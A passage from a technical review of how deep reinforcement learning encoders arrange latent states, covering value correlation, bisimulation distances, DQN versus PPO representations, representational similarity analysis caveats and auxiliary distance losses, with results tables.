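| Mountain Car | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1,672 | 1,125 |
| Breakout | 0.43 | 0.03 | 2,440 | 2,067 |
| Space Invaders | 0.95 | 0.08 | 6,017 | 1,875 |
| Asterix | 0.96 | −0.02 | 29,950 | 4,879 |

The last three tasks are simplified versions of Atari games. The episode counts are averages over five trained networks, with ten runs of linear Q-learning on each. A run that never reached the target counted as the maximum number of episodes (30,000 for Asterix). The benefit was greatest in Asterix and Space Invaders, where the penalty also reduced the correlation most. In Mountain Car, the averages are misleading because a few networks did very badly. The median network needed 157 episodes without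 the penalty and 595 with it.

These results are compatible with the failure in the maze because the new tasks were much closer to the old ones. Lunar Lander and Mountain Car had slightly shifted goals, and the other three used fresh starts of the same game. The linear learner also only had to reach a target, whereas Wang and colleagues required it to beat a full network trained from scratch. The paper does suggest that very low orthogonality makes a latent space hard for a linear head to use.

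### Transfer between Atari game modes

Wang and colleagues then applied their method to Rainbow, the extended DQN, in Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. Each game has several modes. In Freeway, for example, the default mode has light, slow traffic, while other modes add trucks, heavier traffic or different speeds. They trained Rainbow on a game's default mode for 200 million frames, then froze its three convolutional layers, which output 3,136 numbers, and trained a new value head on another mode for 10 million frames.

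Agents using the trained encoder generally did better than agents trained from scratch for the same 10 million frames, even in some Freeway modes with quite different traffic. Agents using a frozen random encoder of the same design generally failed to learn the new modes.

Of the six properties, complexity reduction rose most with training. Orthogonality and sparsity also increased markedly, while diversity rose only slightly. The trained encoder's high complexity reduction and medium diversity matched those of the best encoders in the maze. However, the Atari experiment compared one type of trained encoder with a random one. Training changes many things about an encoder, and any of them could account for the better transfer, so the experiment cannot show which property helped.

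Dynamics awareness did not follow the pattern seen in the maze. It rose in Freeway but fell substantially in Space Invaders and Breakout, ending at a medium-low level in all three games. Successive screens look alike, so even a random encoder gives them similar latent states, and dynamics awareness started fairly high in Space Invaders and Breakout. Wang and colleagues point out that walls in the maze and traffic in Freeway behave the same way whatever the agent does, whereas a good player of the other two games gradually destroys most of the objects on the screen. They speculate that a trained encoder might give similar latent states to screens throughout a well-played game, which would reduce $D_{\text{random}}$ and therefore dynamics awareness. They conclude that the property may matter in goal-reaching tasks but not in every environment.

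In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that it is always necessary. They measured how easily one can distinguish pairs of latent states from consecutive observations from pairs taken at unrelated times. In PPO agents trained on Procgen, when the policy and value function had separate encoders, this measure was 96% lower in the policy's encoder and 324% higher in the value function's than in a shared encoder.

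Their example of an assembly-line inspector shows why a policy can do without this property. The inspector has to accept good parts and reject defective ones, so the smallest encoder that allows perfect decisions has only two latent states, "accept" and "reject". The current latent state gives no information about the next one, because a defect in one part does not predict a defect in the next. The result for the value function suggests that information about what follows is more useful for predicting returns than for choosing actions.

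### What the failure of a random encoder means

The random encoder may have done poorly in Atari because the training period was short, not necessarily because it loses information the agent needs. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on frozen random encoders for far longer. Three Breakout agents scored 221, 351 and 303 after 400 to 853 million steps, compared with 388 for an agent with a trained encoder. Even the shortest of these runs had at least 40 times as much training as the value heads in Wang and colleagues' transfer test.

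The high scores came from a version of Breakout without random repeats of the agent's previous action. When Norton tested the same three agents with random repeats, their scores fell by 41% to 93%. The agents may therefore have relied partly on fixed sequences of actions.

Norton's *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) gives one reason for the slow learning. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so a random encoder's latent states all share a large constant component. Many units in the next layer then output 0 for almost every screen and stop learning. With ordinary screens, none of the PPO agents with a frozen random encoder reached a training score of 18 in 50 million steps. When Norton subtracted the average screen from each input, all of them reached it within 5 million, about as fast as agents with trained encoders on ordinary screens.

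A weighted sum of the random encoders' outputs could still predict the positions of the ball and paddles on ordinary screens, with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. In Breakout, however, subtracting the average screen did not close the gap. The average training score over 50 million steps was between 21 and 24 with a frozen encoder and between 219 and 241 with a trained one on ordinary screens. Random encoders may therefore fail for different reasons in different games. These agents used PPO, so the results may not apply exactly to Rainbow.

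Adding the same fixed vector to every latent state leaves the distances between them unchanged, but it can affect how many units in the next layer stay active. In another of Norton's experiments, on Pong, one vector left between 56 and 63 of that layer's 64 units active after training, while a different vector left only 2 or 3. For a given set of values, the value correlation, complexity reduction and diversity would be the same in both cases. More active units do not guarantee better learning, though. When Norton kept more units active in Breakout by greatly reducing the layer's learning rate, the agents scored lower.

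## Comparing agents trained by different algorithms

Most of the encoders compared so far came from agents that learn by predicting values. PPO trains its policy directly, so it may represent the same states differently even when it solves a task equally well. Halvagal and colleagues tested this by training DQN and PPO on the same maze and checking which states each agent represented as similar.

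### Averages over chosen groups of pairs

They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each representation, RSA makes a table of the similarities between every pair of states, then compares the tables. The size of a table depends only on the number of states, so RSA can compare two networks, or a network and a brain, without matching up their units. The value correlation is a simple case of RSA that correlates a table of latent distances with a table of value differences.

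One can also compare latent distances with differences in any other property of the states. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021) recorded the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity in frames of Pong. Differences in these features had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with differences in pixels. Distances in the first layer of a DQN closely matched differences in pixels (a correlation of 0.9), while distances in the third and fourth layers had correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 with differences in the game features.

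Halvagal and colleagues use a different version. They choose a group of pairs that share some property and compare the group's average similarity with the average over all pairs, before and after training. For example, suppose an agent can move left or right along a corridor of five cells with the goal in the middle. The other cells are at positions −2, −1, 1 and 2. An untrained encoder outputs two numbers for each cell. The first is 1 if the cell is two steps from the goal and −1 if it is one step away, and the second is 1 on the right of the goal and −1 on the left. Suppose that training for value doubles the first number, while training for action doubles the second. The average cosine similarities are then:

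| Pairs of cells | Untrained | Trained for value | Trained for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distance from the goal (−2 and 2, −1 and 1) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Same best action (−2 and −1, 1 and 2) | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| All six pairs | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The two trained encoders contain the same information, although they look like opposites. A linear head could compute both the value and the best action from either one. A high group average therefore shows which differences are given little weight in the latent space, but not that the encoder has discarded them. Halvagal and colleagues call the learned representations "invariant", which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

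This kind of analysis can also make similar networks look different. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to compute whether a sum is odd or even. Two such networks could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features.

Symmetrical inputs cause a further problem. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) illustrates it with four ReLU units that respond to directions on a circle. After all the units' preferred directions are rotated by the same angle, a linear head can still recover every direction exactly. But the cosine similarity between the units' outputs for two directions 90 degrees apart can take any value from 0 to 0.5, depending on the rotation. Two training runs could settle on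 different rotations, so a difference between one DQN agent and one PPO agent might not come from the algorithms.

### Equivalent states after relabelling actions

An MDP homomorphism maps one decision process onto another, often smaller, one while preserving rewards and transition probabilities. It may relabel the actions differently in each state, whereas the bisimulation distance must match actions by name.

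Halvagal and colleagues' example is a grid of two by two cells with the goal in one corner, say the top right. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps the top-left and bottom-right cells. If one also swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", nothing about the task changes. Moving right from the top-left cell reaches the goal, and so does moving up from the bottom-right cell. In general, a reflection or other symmetry $g$ must satisfy

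$$r(s,a) = r(g(s),g(a)), \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = P(g(s') \mid g(s),g(a))$$

for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$. The two swapped cells are then equivalent, and the agent can use what it learns in one of them in the other. The grid has 16 combinations of state and action, and the symmetry matches them in pairs, leaving only eight different Q-values to learn.

van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, built such symmetries into networks, which then learned faster than ordinary ones in a grid world, Pong and a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. They also state a known result that matters for comparing latent distances with values: equivalent states always have the same optimal value. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) proves it for continuous states and actions too.

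Equivalent states can have different best actions. If the discount factor is 0.9 and episodes end at the goal with a reward of 1, both swapped cells have a value of 1. In the top-left cell, "right" has a Q-value of 1 and "up", which hits a wall, has a Q-value of 0.9. In the bottom-right cell, these Q-values are reversed.

One can also group states by best action alone. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman list five kinds of grouping, from states with the same rewards and transitions to states that share only a best action. Q-learning may settle on a suboptimal policy if it treats all states with the same best action as one state, but methods that search for a policy directly may still work.

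### DQN and PPO in a labyrinth

Halvagal and colleagues' maze copies the layout of the one used in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). After a wrong turn at one of the six forks on the way to the goal, the branches ahead are all equally bad, so many states in them are equivalent. The DQN and PPO agents had identical encoders and received the same images, and both learned to solve the maze.

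In the trained DQN, equivalent states had much more similar latent states than average pairs did, while states with the same best action had latent states about as similar as average. With PPO, latent states were similar when the best action was the same, and those of equivalent states were no more similar than average.

The two groups of pairs overlap, so Halvagal and colleagues counted them. Equivalent pairs make up 2.4% of all pairs, and pairs with the same best action make up 30%. Of the equivalent pairs, 62% share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent. These figures divide all the pairs as follows:

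| | Same best action | Different best action |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivalent** | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| **Not equivalent** | 28.5% | 69.1% |

Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the overlap cannot explain PPO's result, because so few pairs with the same best action are equivalent. They use the overlap to explain the slight similarity DQN gives these pairs, but the overlap can account for very little similarity. If equivalent pairs had a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the average similarity would be 0.05 for pairs with the same best action and 0.024 for all pairs.

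In PPO's latent space, equivalent pairs were no more similar than average, which is surprising given the overlap. If PPO grouped states purely by best action, they would be, because equivalent pairs share a best action 62% of the time, compared with 30% for all pairs. Something besides the best action must therefore affect PPO's latent distances, perhaps the agent's position in the image. Reporting the average similarity for each of the four cells in the table would make this easier to investigate.

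DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their objective, since DQN learns from stored transitions and PPO learns only from recent play. To separate the effects of data and objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, Deep SARSA, which predicts values as DQN does but learns from its current policy as PPO does. On a smaller maze with four forks, Deep SARSA made equivalent states similar, as DQN did. This is good evidence that the difference in how DQN and PPO represent states comes from the learning objective and not from how the agents collect data.

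The SARSA agent needed extra help to learn, so Halvagal and colleagues added a shaping reward based on its distance from the goal. Because equivalent states are the same distance from the goal, this reward may have encouraged the agent to group them. Training SARSA without it would be a cleaner test.

Both patterns emerged before the agents reached their best performance and held at most depths of the maze. However, Halvagal and colleagues describe training only one network with each algorithm for the main experiment, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

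### Equivalence or equal value

None of these checks shows whether DQN has learned which states are equivalent or only which states have the same value. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that in this maze, grouping states by value produces the same pattern as grouping them by equivalence. Comparing DQN with SARSA cannot distinguish the two possibilities because SARSA also learns to predict values.

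Grouping by value would also explain why DQN gives so little weight to the best action. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the goal gives a reward of 1. Ten steps from the goal, the best action has a Q-value of 0.914. A step in the wrong direction makes the path two steps longer, so its Q-value is 0.895, about 0.02 lower. A state 100 steps from the goal has a value of 0.370. Differences in value between distant parts of the maze are therefore much larger than differences between actions in the same state, and they could dominate the latent distances.

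Equivalent states have the same optimal value in every environment, so a different maze would not remove the ambiguity by itself. The informative pairs have equal values but are not equivalent. For example, states A and B from the discussion of bisimulation both have a value of 0.9, but A gives a reward immediately and B gives one a step later.

A tree-shaped maze can contain such pairs too. Suppose all corridors between forks have the same length and six correct choices lead to the goal. An agent that takes a wrong turn at the first fork reaches a junction seven corridors from the goal. An agent that turns correctly at the first fork, takes a wrong turn at the second and continues to the next junction is also seven corridors away. The two junctions have the same value, but the dead ends are five corridors beyond the first junction and three beyond the second, so no relabelling of actions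 makes them equivalent.

If a DQN makes pairs of states with equal Q-values but different behaviour as similar as equivalent pairs, value alone can explain the result. If equivalent pairs are clearly more similar, the latent distances reflect something about the environment beyond value. The distance between the observations in a pair should be similar across the two groups, so that differences in appearance do not determine the result. One should also repeat the test during training, because the result may change. In Albers's grid with copied states, a small DQN initially kept states with equal Q-values but different behaviour apart in latent space.

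### Mirror images in Cartpole and Pong

Halvagal and colleagues looked for the same difference in two tasks where they could not work out all the equivalent states. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole. They sampled 500 states and reflected each one, so that a cart moving right with its pole leaning right became a cart moving left with its pole leaning left. The agent should choose opposite actions in a state and its reflection.

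In both DQN and PPO, latent states were similar when the agent chose the same action and had negative similarity when it chose opposite actions. Only DQN made mirrored states more similar than random pairs. In the labyrinth, by contrast, the two algorithms had differed in whether they grouped states by action.

In Pong, Halvagal and colleagues flipped the screen from top to bottom. DQN represented mirrored screens as only slightly more similar than random pairs, and PPO represented them as no more similar. PPO instead grouped screens by action in its last layers. The researchers suggest that convolutional layers, which process small areas of the image, may be poorly suited to representing a symmetry of the whole screen.

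Both tasks have the same ambiguity as the labyrinth, because a state and its exact mirror image have the same optimal value.

### Transfer between Atari games

If DQN captures more of an environment's structure, its encoder might help it learn a related game. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers and trained them on another game for 20 million steps. These are the average scores over three seeds at the end of training, with and without the earlier game:

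| New game | Earlier game | DQN without | DQN with | PPO without | PPO with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

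DQN scored higher with earlier training in five of the six cases, and PPO in only one. But most of DQN's gains were no larger than the spread between runs, and its largest change was a drop in score when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong.

Halvagal and colleagues link that loss to a change in the direction of the games' symmetry. Space Invaders and Breakout are symmetrical from left to right, and Pong from top to bottom. The symmetry shared by Space Invaders and Breakout would also explain why DQN gained most when going from the first to the second. However, the explanation fits only some of the results, because Breakout and Pong differ in symmetry and DQN still scored slightly higher going either way between them.

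Other studies give little reason to expect DQN to transfer well in general. Sabatelli (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, tested three versions of DQN and found that earlier training usually hurt learning on a new task. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) reports 111 experiments with three other Atari games, in which the benefit of earlier training varied widely and could depend on which game the agent learned first.

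Halvagal and colleagues describe their result as a correlation. They propose adding a loss that makes PPO group equivalent states, then checking whether PPO transfers better. That would be stronger evidence than comparing DQN with PPO, which differ in many other ways that could affect transfer.

### A language model given the maze as text

Halvagal and colleagues also described a maze with 15 junctions in text to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model. They numbered the junctions randomly, so the numbers did not reveal the layout. They asked the model to find the goal from each junction and recorded its activations just after the prompt named the starting point. They did not train the model on the task.

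Across six ways of describing the maze, starting points with the same best action had similar activations. Equivalent starting points stood out clearly only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree of text characters. The effect was weaker when the prompt listed the corridors in order, and absent when the same list was shuffled. Equivalent junctions were compared with others at the same depth in the tree, so depth alone cannot explain the result. The layout of the drawing might explain it, because equivalent junctions can occupy similar places in the drawing. Drawing the same maze with its branches in a different order would help test this.

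### Separate encoders for the policy and the values

PPO is an actor-critic method. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts values.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of why the actor and critic may need different latent states. In the game Ninja, two levels begin with the same arrangement of objects but different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a final reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the starting states are worth about 7.9 and 6.1. The critic has to distinguish the levels to predict these values, perhaps by memorising their backgrounds. The actor would do better to ignore the difference, since backgrounds don't help it choose actions in a new level.

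Garcin and colleagues measured how the information in PPO's latent states changes when the actor and critic have separate encoders. The figures are averages for the Procgen games and show changes from a shared encoder:

| Information in the latent states | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
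| Which action the agent took between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |

The first and third rows fit the idea that the two encoders specialise. The second row is surprising because the actor's encoder contains more information about values even though it is no longer trained to predict them.

Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the agent's experience. The critic still estimates whether actions turned out better than expected, and this steers the policy towards observations that contain more information about value. The separate actor's encoder keeps about the same share of the available information as the shared encoder (90.1% compared with 89.3%). A higher value correlation in the separate actor might therefore come from the states it visits, so a fair comparison requires giving both encoders the same observations.

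The critic's latent states can also predict values perfectly but lack the information needed to choose good actions. In Garcin and colleagues' example of an assembly-line inspector, the value under the best policy depends on how many parts are left to inspect, not on whether the current part is defective. The smallest encoder that predicts these values perfectly would give a good part and a defective part the same latent state when the same number of parts remain. Its value correlation could be perfect, but accepting a defective part ends the episode, so an agent that relied on this encoder would do best to reject every part.

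For an actor-critic agent, investigators should therefore measure the critic's encoder against value differences and the actor's encoder against differences in the policy. One simple measure of the latter is

$$d_{\text{policy}}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \lvert \pi(a \mid s_i) - \pi(a \mid s_j)\rvert$$

The policy difference is 0 when the agent chooses each action with the same probability in both states, and 1 when it never chooses the same action in both. The two starting states in Ninja should have a policy difference near 0, so an actor that places them close together is working correctly even though their values differ.

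Both comparisons are necessary for a shared encoder. Its latent distances still limit how far the predicted values can differ. But a low correlation between these distances and value differences may mean that the policy has more influence on how the latent states are arranged, as it appeared to in Halvagal and colleagues' PPO agent for the labyrinth.

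## Changing the latent distances in training to see whether they matter

Other researchers have already run experiments like the one Halvagal and colleagues proposed for PPO. They added a term to the training loss that sets the distances between latent states, then compared the resulting agents with agents trained without the term.

### Why a correlation is not enough

A property of the latent states can rise and fall with an agent's performance without causing it. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an ordinary DQN with a method called SCORER on a simplified version of Breakout. During the first 40 million steps, SCORER's latent states had a higher effective rank (they used more dimensions) than the DQN's, and its lead in score was largest. The paper says its experiments cannot establish that one caused the other.

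Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, show how such a correlation can mislead. They trained DQNs only on recorded Atari games. When they varied only the learning rate of one algorithm, agents with a higher effective rank scored better. When they included more kinds of network and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some low-rank agents scored as well as the best agents in the narrow comparison, and some high-rank agents scored badly.

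The activation function explains part of this. Switching from ReLU to tanh, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1, raised the effective rank by about 67. On the game Gravitar, ReLU networks with an above-median rank outscored the rest by 1.15 on a normalised scale, but for tanh networks the gap was only 0.19. Something that varied with rank in the ReLU networks, such as the number of units stuck at 0, may explain their scores.

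Gulcehre and colleagues point out that one cannot set the rank directly, but can only change something else, such as the loss, and see how both rank and performance change. The same is true of latent distances. A loss that changes them also gives the encoder extra training, and may give it information about the environment that the rewards alone would not. A good experiment therefore needs a comparison loss that provides the same extra training and information but leads to different distances.

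### Training a DQN to match the bisimulation distance

Albers and colleagues trained DQNs on their 3-by-3 grid with an auxiliary loss that makes latent distances proportional to the bisimulation distance $d_B$, which measures how differently two states behave. They first computed $d_B$ for every pair of states. At each update, the loss gives every latent state $z_i$ a target position:

$$z_i^* = z_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}\Big(d_{\max}\, d_B(i,j) - d_z(i,j)\Big)\frac{z_i - z_j}{d_z(i,j)}$$

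The constant $d_{\max}$ sets the overall scale. The bracket is the amount by which the distance between two states should grow, and the fraction is a unit vector pointing from $z_j$ to $z_i$. Suppose there are only two states, with latent states at 0 and 1 on a line, and they should be 0.4 apart. The bracket is −0.6, so each latent state moves 0.3 towards the other, to 0.3 and 0.7. With more states, the moves for all pairs add up. The loss is the mean squared distance between the latent states and their targets.

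Albers and colleagues found that this worked better than penalising the errors in the distances directly. If the targets stay fixed during an update, both losses push each latent state in the same direction, so the advantage may come from how strongly each loss pushes.

The loss did change the distances. The network with 10 hidden units and the 0–4 encoding ended with a bisimulation correlation of only 0.11 without the loss, but reached 0.98 with it.

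Albers and colleagues then tested the networks on unfamiliar values of the irrelevant feature, drawn from ranges up to 1,000 times as wide as in training. Networks trained with the loss generally chose the best action more often when the range was somewhat wider, but less often when it was extremely wide. They think this happened because the networks had only partly learned to ignore the feature, so extreme values still moved their latent states, and because the bisimulation arrangement barely separates states with different best actions.

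Large networks were another exception. When Albers and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the auxiliary loss to zero and kept training, networks with large hidden layers began to separate observations by the irrelevant feature again. They also performed worse with wide ranges than smaller networks did. Nothing in the ordinary DQN loss makes a large network keep the arrangement, so the auxiliary loss may have to stay on throughout training.

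They also repeated the retraining test on the grid with changed dynamics. Networks trained with the auxiliary loss had lower errors in their Q-values, except those with very small hidden layers. Because the networks compared here had the same size and inputs, layer size cannot explain this result, though it might explain the one for the ordinary networks.

It is still unclear whether the distances themselves helped. The table of bisimulation distances specifies exactly which observations are equivalent, so the network predictably learns to ignore the irrelevant feature. The paper does not compare this network with one trained to match differences in Q-values. In this grid, both targets produce the same nine groups, but with different spacing. If networks trained on either target generalised equally well, the benefit would come from merging equivalent observations and not from the distances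 between groups.

### A large study of learned behavioural distances

Methods for larger environments can only estimate these distances. Luo and colleagues tested whether such estimates help agents ignore distractions. They compared five methods that use a distance loss (DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR) to two that don't, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DeepMDP. SAC learns a policy and Q-values from stored transitions, and all the other methods in the study build on it. DeepMDP adds its reward and transition losses.

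In each task, the agent controls a simulated body, such as a walker or a robot finger. In 20 of the tasks it receives numbers describing the body's state, along with irrelevant random numbers. In the other 14 it receives images, with backgrounds that include photographs, videos and random noise. There were 370 combinations of task and distraction, with 12 training seeds for tasks with numerical inputs and five for those with images.

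SimSR did best on most of the tasks with numerical inputs, and RAP did best on most of the image tasks. Taken alone, these results suggest that distance losses help. But SAC and DeepMDP were also competitive, and DBC, a common baseline in earlier work, was consistently the worst.

Luo and colleagues then looked for the source of SimSR's advantage. SimSR scales every latent vector to length 1, whereas most of the other methods had no normalisation on tasks with numerical inputs. The researchers added layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the units of each latent vector so that they have a fixed average and spread. These are the average returns over six of the tasks, where the maximum is 1,000:

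| Method | Distance loss | Predicts next latent state | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR without any distance loss. Separately, SimSR did much worse when its encoder no longer learned from predicting the next latent state. Prediction and normalisation together therefore seem to account for most of SimSR's success, but they are not enough, since DBC and RAP had both and still scored far lower.

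Returns are an indirect way to judge an encoder, so Luo and colleagues also computed the denoising factor, which is high when different distractions barely change the latent state. This score also depends on the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that keeps returning to the same few states can inflate it. They therefore let a SAC agent collect all the data, and trained a second encoder on that data using only the loss under test. The second encoder had no influence on the agent.

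Encoders trained only on a distance loss learned to ignore some of the noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its own next latent state. Adding a distance loss to the prediction loss generally did not improve denoising further. The test even favoured the distance losses, because the exact bisimulation distance between two views of the same state is zero, so an encoder whose distances matched it perfectly would get the highest possible denoising factor.

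Latent distances may still matter despite these results. The encoder trained on prediction had the better-organised distances, although no loss set them directly. The results are also for estimated distances, which differ from the exact ones that Albers and colleagues used. All the agents were built on SAC and controlled simulated bodies, so the results might be different in games with a few discrete actions.

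The study also found a weakness in earlier tests. Most used greyscale videos as backgrounds, but these were barely harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. SAC's returns fell little even when the videos were new to the agent, so these tests left little room for a distance loss to show a benefit. Unfamiliar photographs were much harder for every method. The background photograph never changed during training, so the agents had little chance to learn that it was irrelevant.

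### Learning the distance as well as the encoder

The methods so far fix a formula for latent distance and train the encoder to fit it. *PAMD* learns the formula too. A small network looks at two latent states and outputs a matrix $G$, which gives more weight to some directions than to others:

$$d_G(z,z') = \sqrt{(z-z')^\top\, G(z,z')\,(z-z')}$$

$G$ is built so that two different latent states always have a positive distance. Its diagonal entries add up to almost exactly 1, so the network cannot fit the target by inflating every distance. Suppose two latent states differ by 3 along one axis and 4 along another, so their Euclidean distance is 5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a distance of 3.1, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 3.9.

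In the main comparison, the researchers replaced the distance in a version of DBC that predicts a single next latent state, and left everything else alone. These are the average returns over five seeds on tasks with image inputs:

| Task | DBC | DBC with PAMD |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 710 | 818 |
| Cheetah Run | 350 | 524 |
| Finger Spin | 630 | 860 |
| Hopper Hop | 33 | 181 |

On Cheetah Run, simpler versions that could only reweight individual units scored lower than the full method. The choice of distance therefore affects these agents, although the baseline is one of the weaker methods in Luo and colleagues' study.

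The paper's most useful experiment for judging encoders tests an overly flexible distance. The researchers replaced the distance formula with an ordinary neural network that takes two latent states and can output any number. They froze the encoder of a trained SimSR agent and trained only this distance network on stored transitions. The loss quickly fell close to zero, even though the latent states had not changed. Under the same conditions, PAMD's loss stopped falling well above zero. When the encoder could also learn, PAMD's loss fell to about the same level as the unrestricted network's.

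This supports the paper's warning about flexible distances. In full training on a walking task, the agent with the unrestricted distance also earned much lower returns than ordinary SimSR. Researchers who introduce a learned distance can easily run the frozen-encoder test, since the agent doesn't have to collect new experience.

PAMD also complicates the comparison of latent distances with value differences. Its training shapes $d_G$, and two pairs of latent states with the same $d_G$ can have very different Euclidean distances. An investigator should report how strongly each distance correlates with value differences, because the value head receives the latent states as input and does not use $G$.

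When rewards are sparse, the loss can also be low because the encoder maps every state to the same point. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* cites a bound on the policy-based bisimulation distance, whose weights on rewards and later differences are $c_R$ and $c_T$:

$$d^\pi(s,s') \le \frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\max_{u,v}\lvert r^\pi(u)-r^\pi(v)\rvert$$

Until the agent finds a reward, the right side is zero, so the loss pushes the encoder towards this solution. To prevent this, the paper compares random samples from a reward predictor instead of actual rewards. If the samples have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, those for two states with the same predicted reward still differ by $1.13\sigma$ on average. This keeps the latent states apart, but the separation comes from the predictor's noise, so it doesn't show that the encoder has learned how the states differ.

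### Using value similarity to choose actions

Orfanoudakis and Vergara (2026), in *SAVGO*, train similarity to follow value, and then use it to improve the policy. An encoder turns each combination of state and action into a vector $\zeta$. For two combinations, the method measures the gap between their predicted Q-values on a scale from 0 to 1 and converts it into a target for the cosine similarity of their vectors:

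$$\Delta_{ij} = \min\!\left(\frac{\lvert Q_i - Q_j\rvert}{\beta},\,1\right), \qquad \cos(\zeta_i,\zeta_j) \;\text{should equal}\; 1-2\,\Delta_{ij}^{\lambda}$$

The scale $\beta$ follows the typical gap during training, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply similarity falls. With $\beta = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a gap of 2 gives a target similarity of 0.6, and any gap of 10 or more gives −1.

No encoder can meet all these targets at once, so the trained similarities are always a compromise. If three combinations have Q-values of 0, 10 and 20, the target similarity for each pair is −1, which means the two vectors should point in opposite directions. But three vectors cannot all be opposite to one another, and the lowest average similarity they can have is −0.5.

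To update the policy in a state, SAVGO takes an action proposed by the policy and draws 64 to 256 other candidate actions. It averages the candidates' Q-values, giving more weight to candidates whose vectors are similar to the proposed action's, and adjusts the policy to raise this average.

SAVGO had the highest average score of five methods on the simulated Humanoid, Walker2d and Ant tasks. On HalfCheetah it reached 10,545, behind 12,114 for a method called TQC. Its training took about eight hours on the hardest tasks, compared with two and a half for SAC. Orfanoudakis and Vergara also removed parts of the method, using five seeds for each version:

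| Version | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, for comparison | 10,388 | 5,351 |
| Full SAVGO | 10,546 | 7,687 |
| Encoder frozen, so similarity does not learn to follow value | 8,466 | 6,241 |
| Fixed scale $\beta$ | 4,974 | 5,765 |
| Equal weight for every candidate | 0 | 218 |

Learning the similarity clearly helped in both tasks, but on Humanoid the version with a frozen encoder still beat SAC by 890 points, more than a third of full SAVGO's lead over SAC. Training the similarity with a badly scaled target was worse than not training it at all. The collapse with equal weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average then doesn't depend on the action the policy proposed, which leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from.

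These results show that value-based similarity can be useful when the algorithm uses it to choose actions. We can infer little from them about an ordinary DQN, which never computes a similarity. SAVGO's similarity encoder is also separate from the networks that predict Q-values, so measuring its vectors would not show how those networks represent the same states.

### Scoring an agent on its own training target

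In an ordinary DQN, a high correlation between latent distance and bisimulation distance is independent evidence about what the agent learned, because the loss does not include the bisimulation distance. After training with Albers and colleagues' auxiliary loss, a correlation of 0.98 shows that the optimisation worked. This check is necessary, since one cannot test the effect of distances that did not change, but the correlation is no longer independent evidence. The same applies to comparing SAVGO's vectors with value differences.

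In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in neuroscience. They started with random numbers and adjusted them directly to increase their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. One of their similarity measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities between items. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. The adjusted numbers reached a CKA close to the maximum of 1, but a decoder identified which task the monkey was doing less accurately from them than from the real recordings. CKA depends mainly on the directions in which the data vary most, and the missing information was in directions with less variation. Euclidean distances have the same bias, so a high value correlation could also hide missing information.

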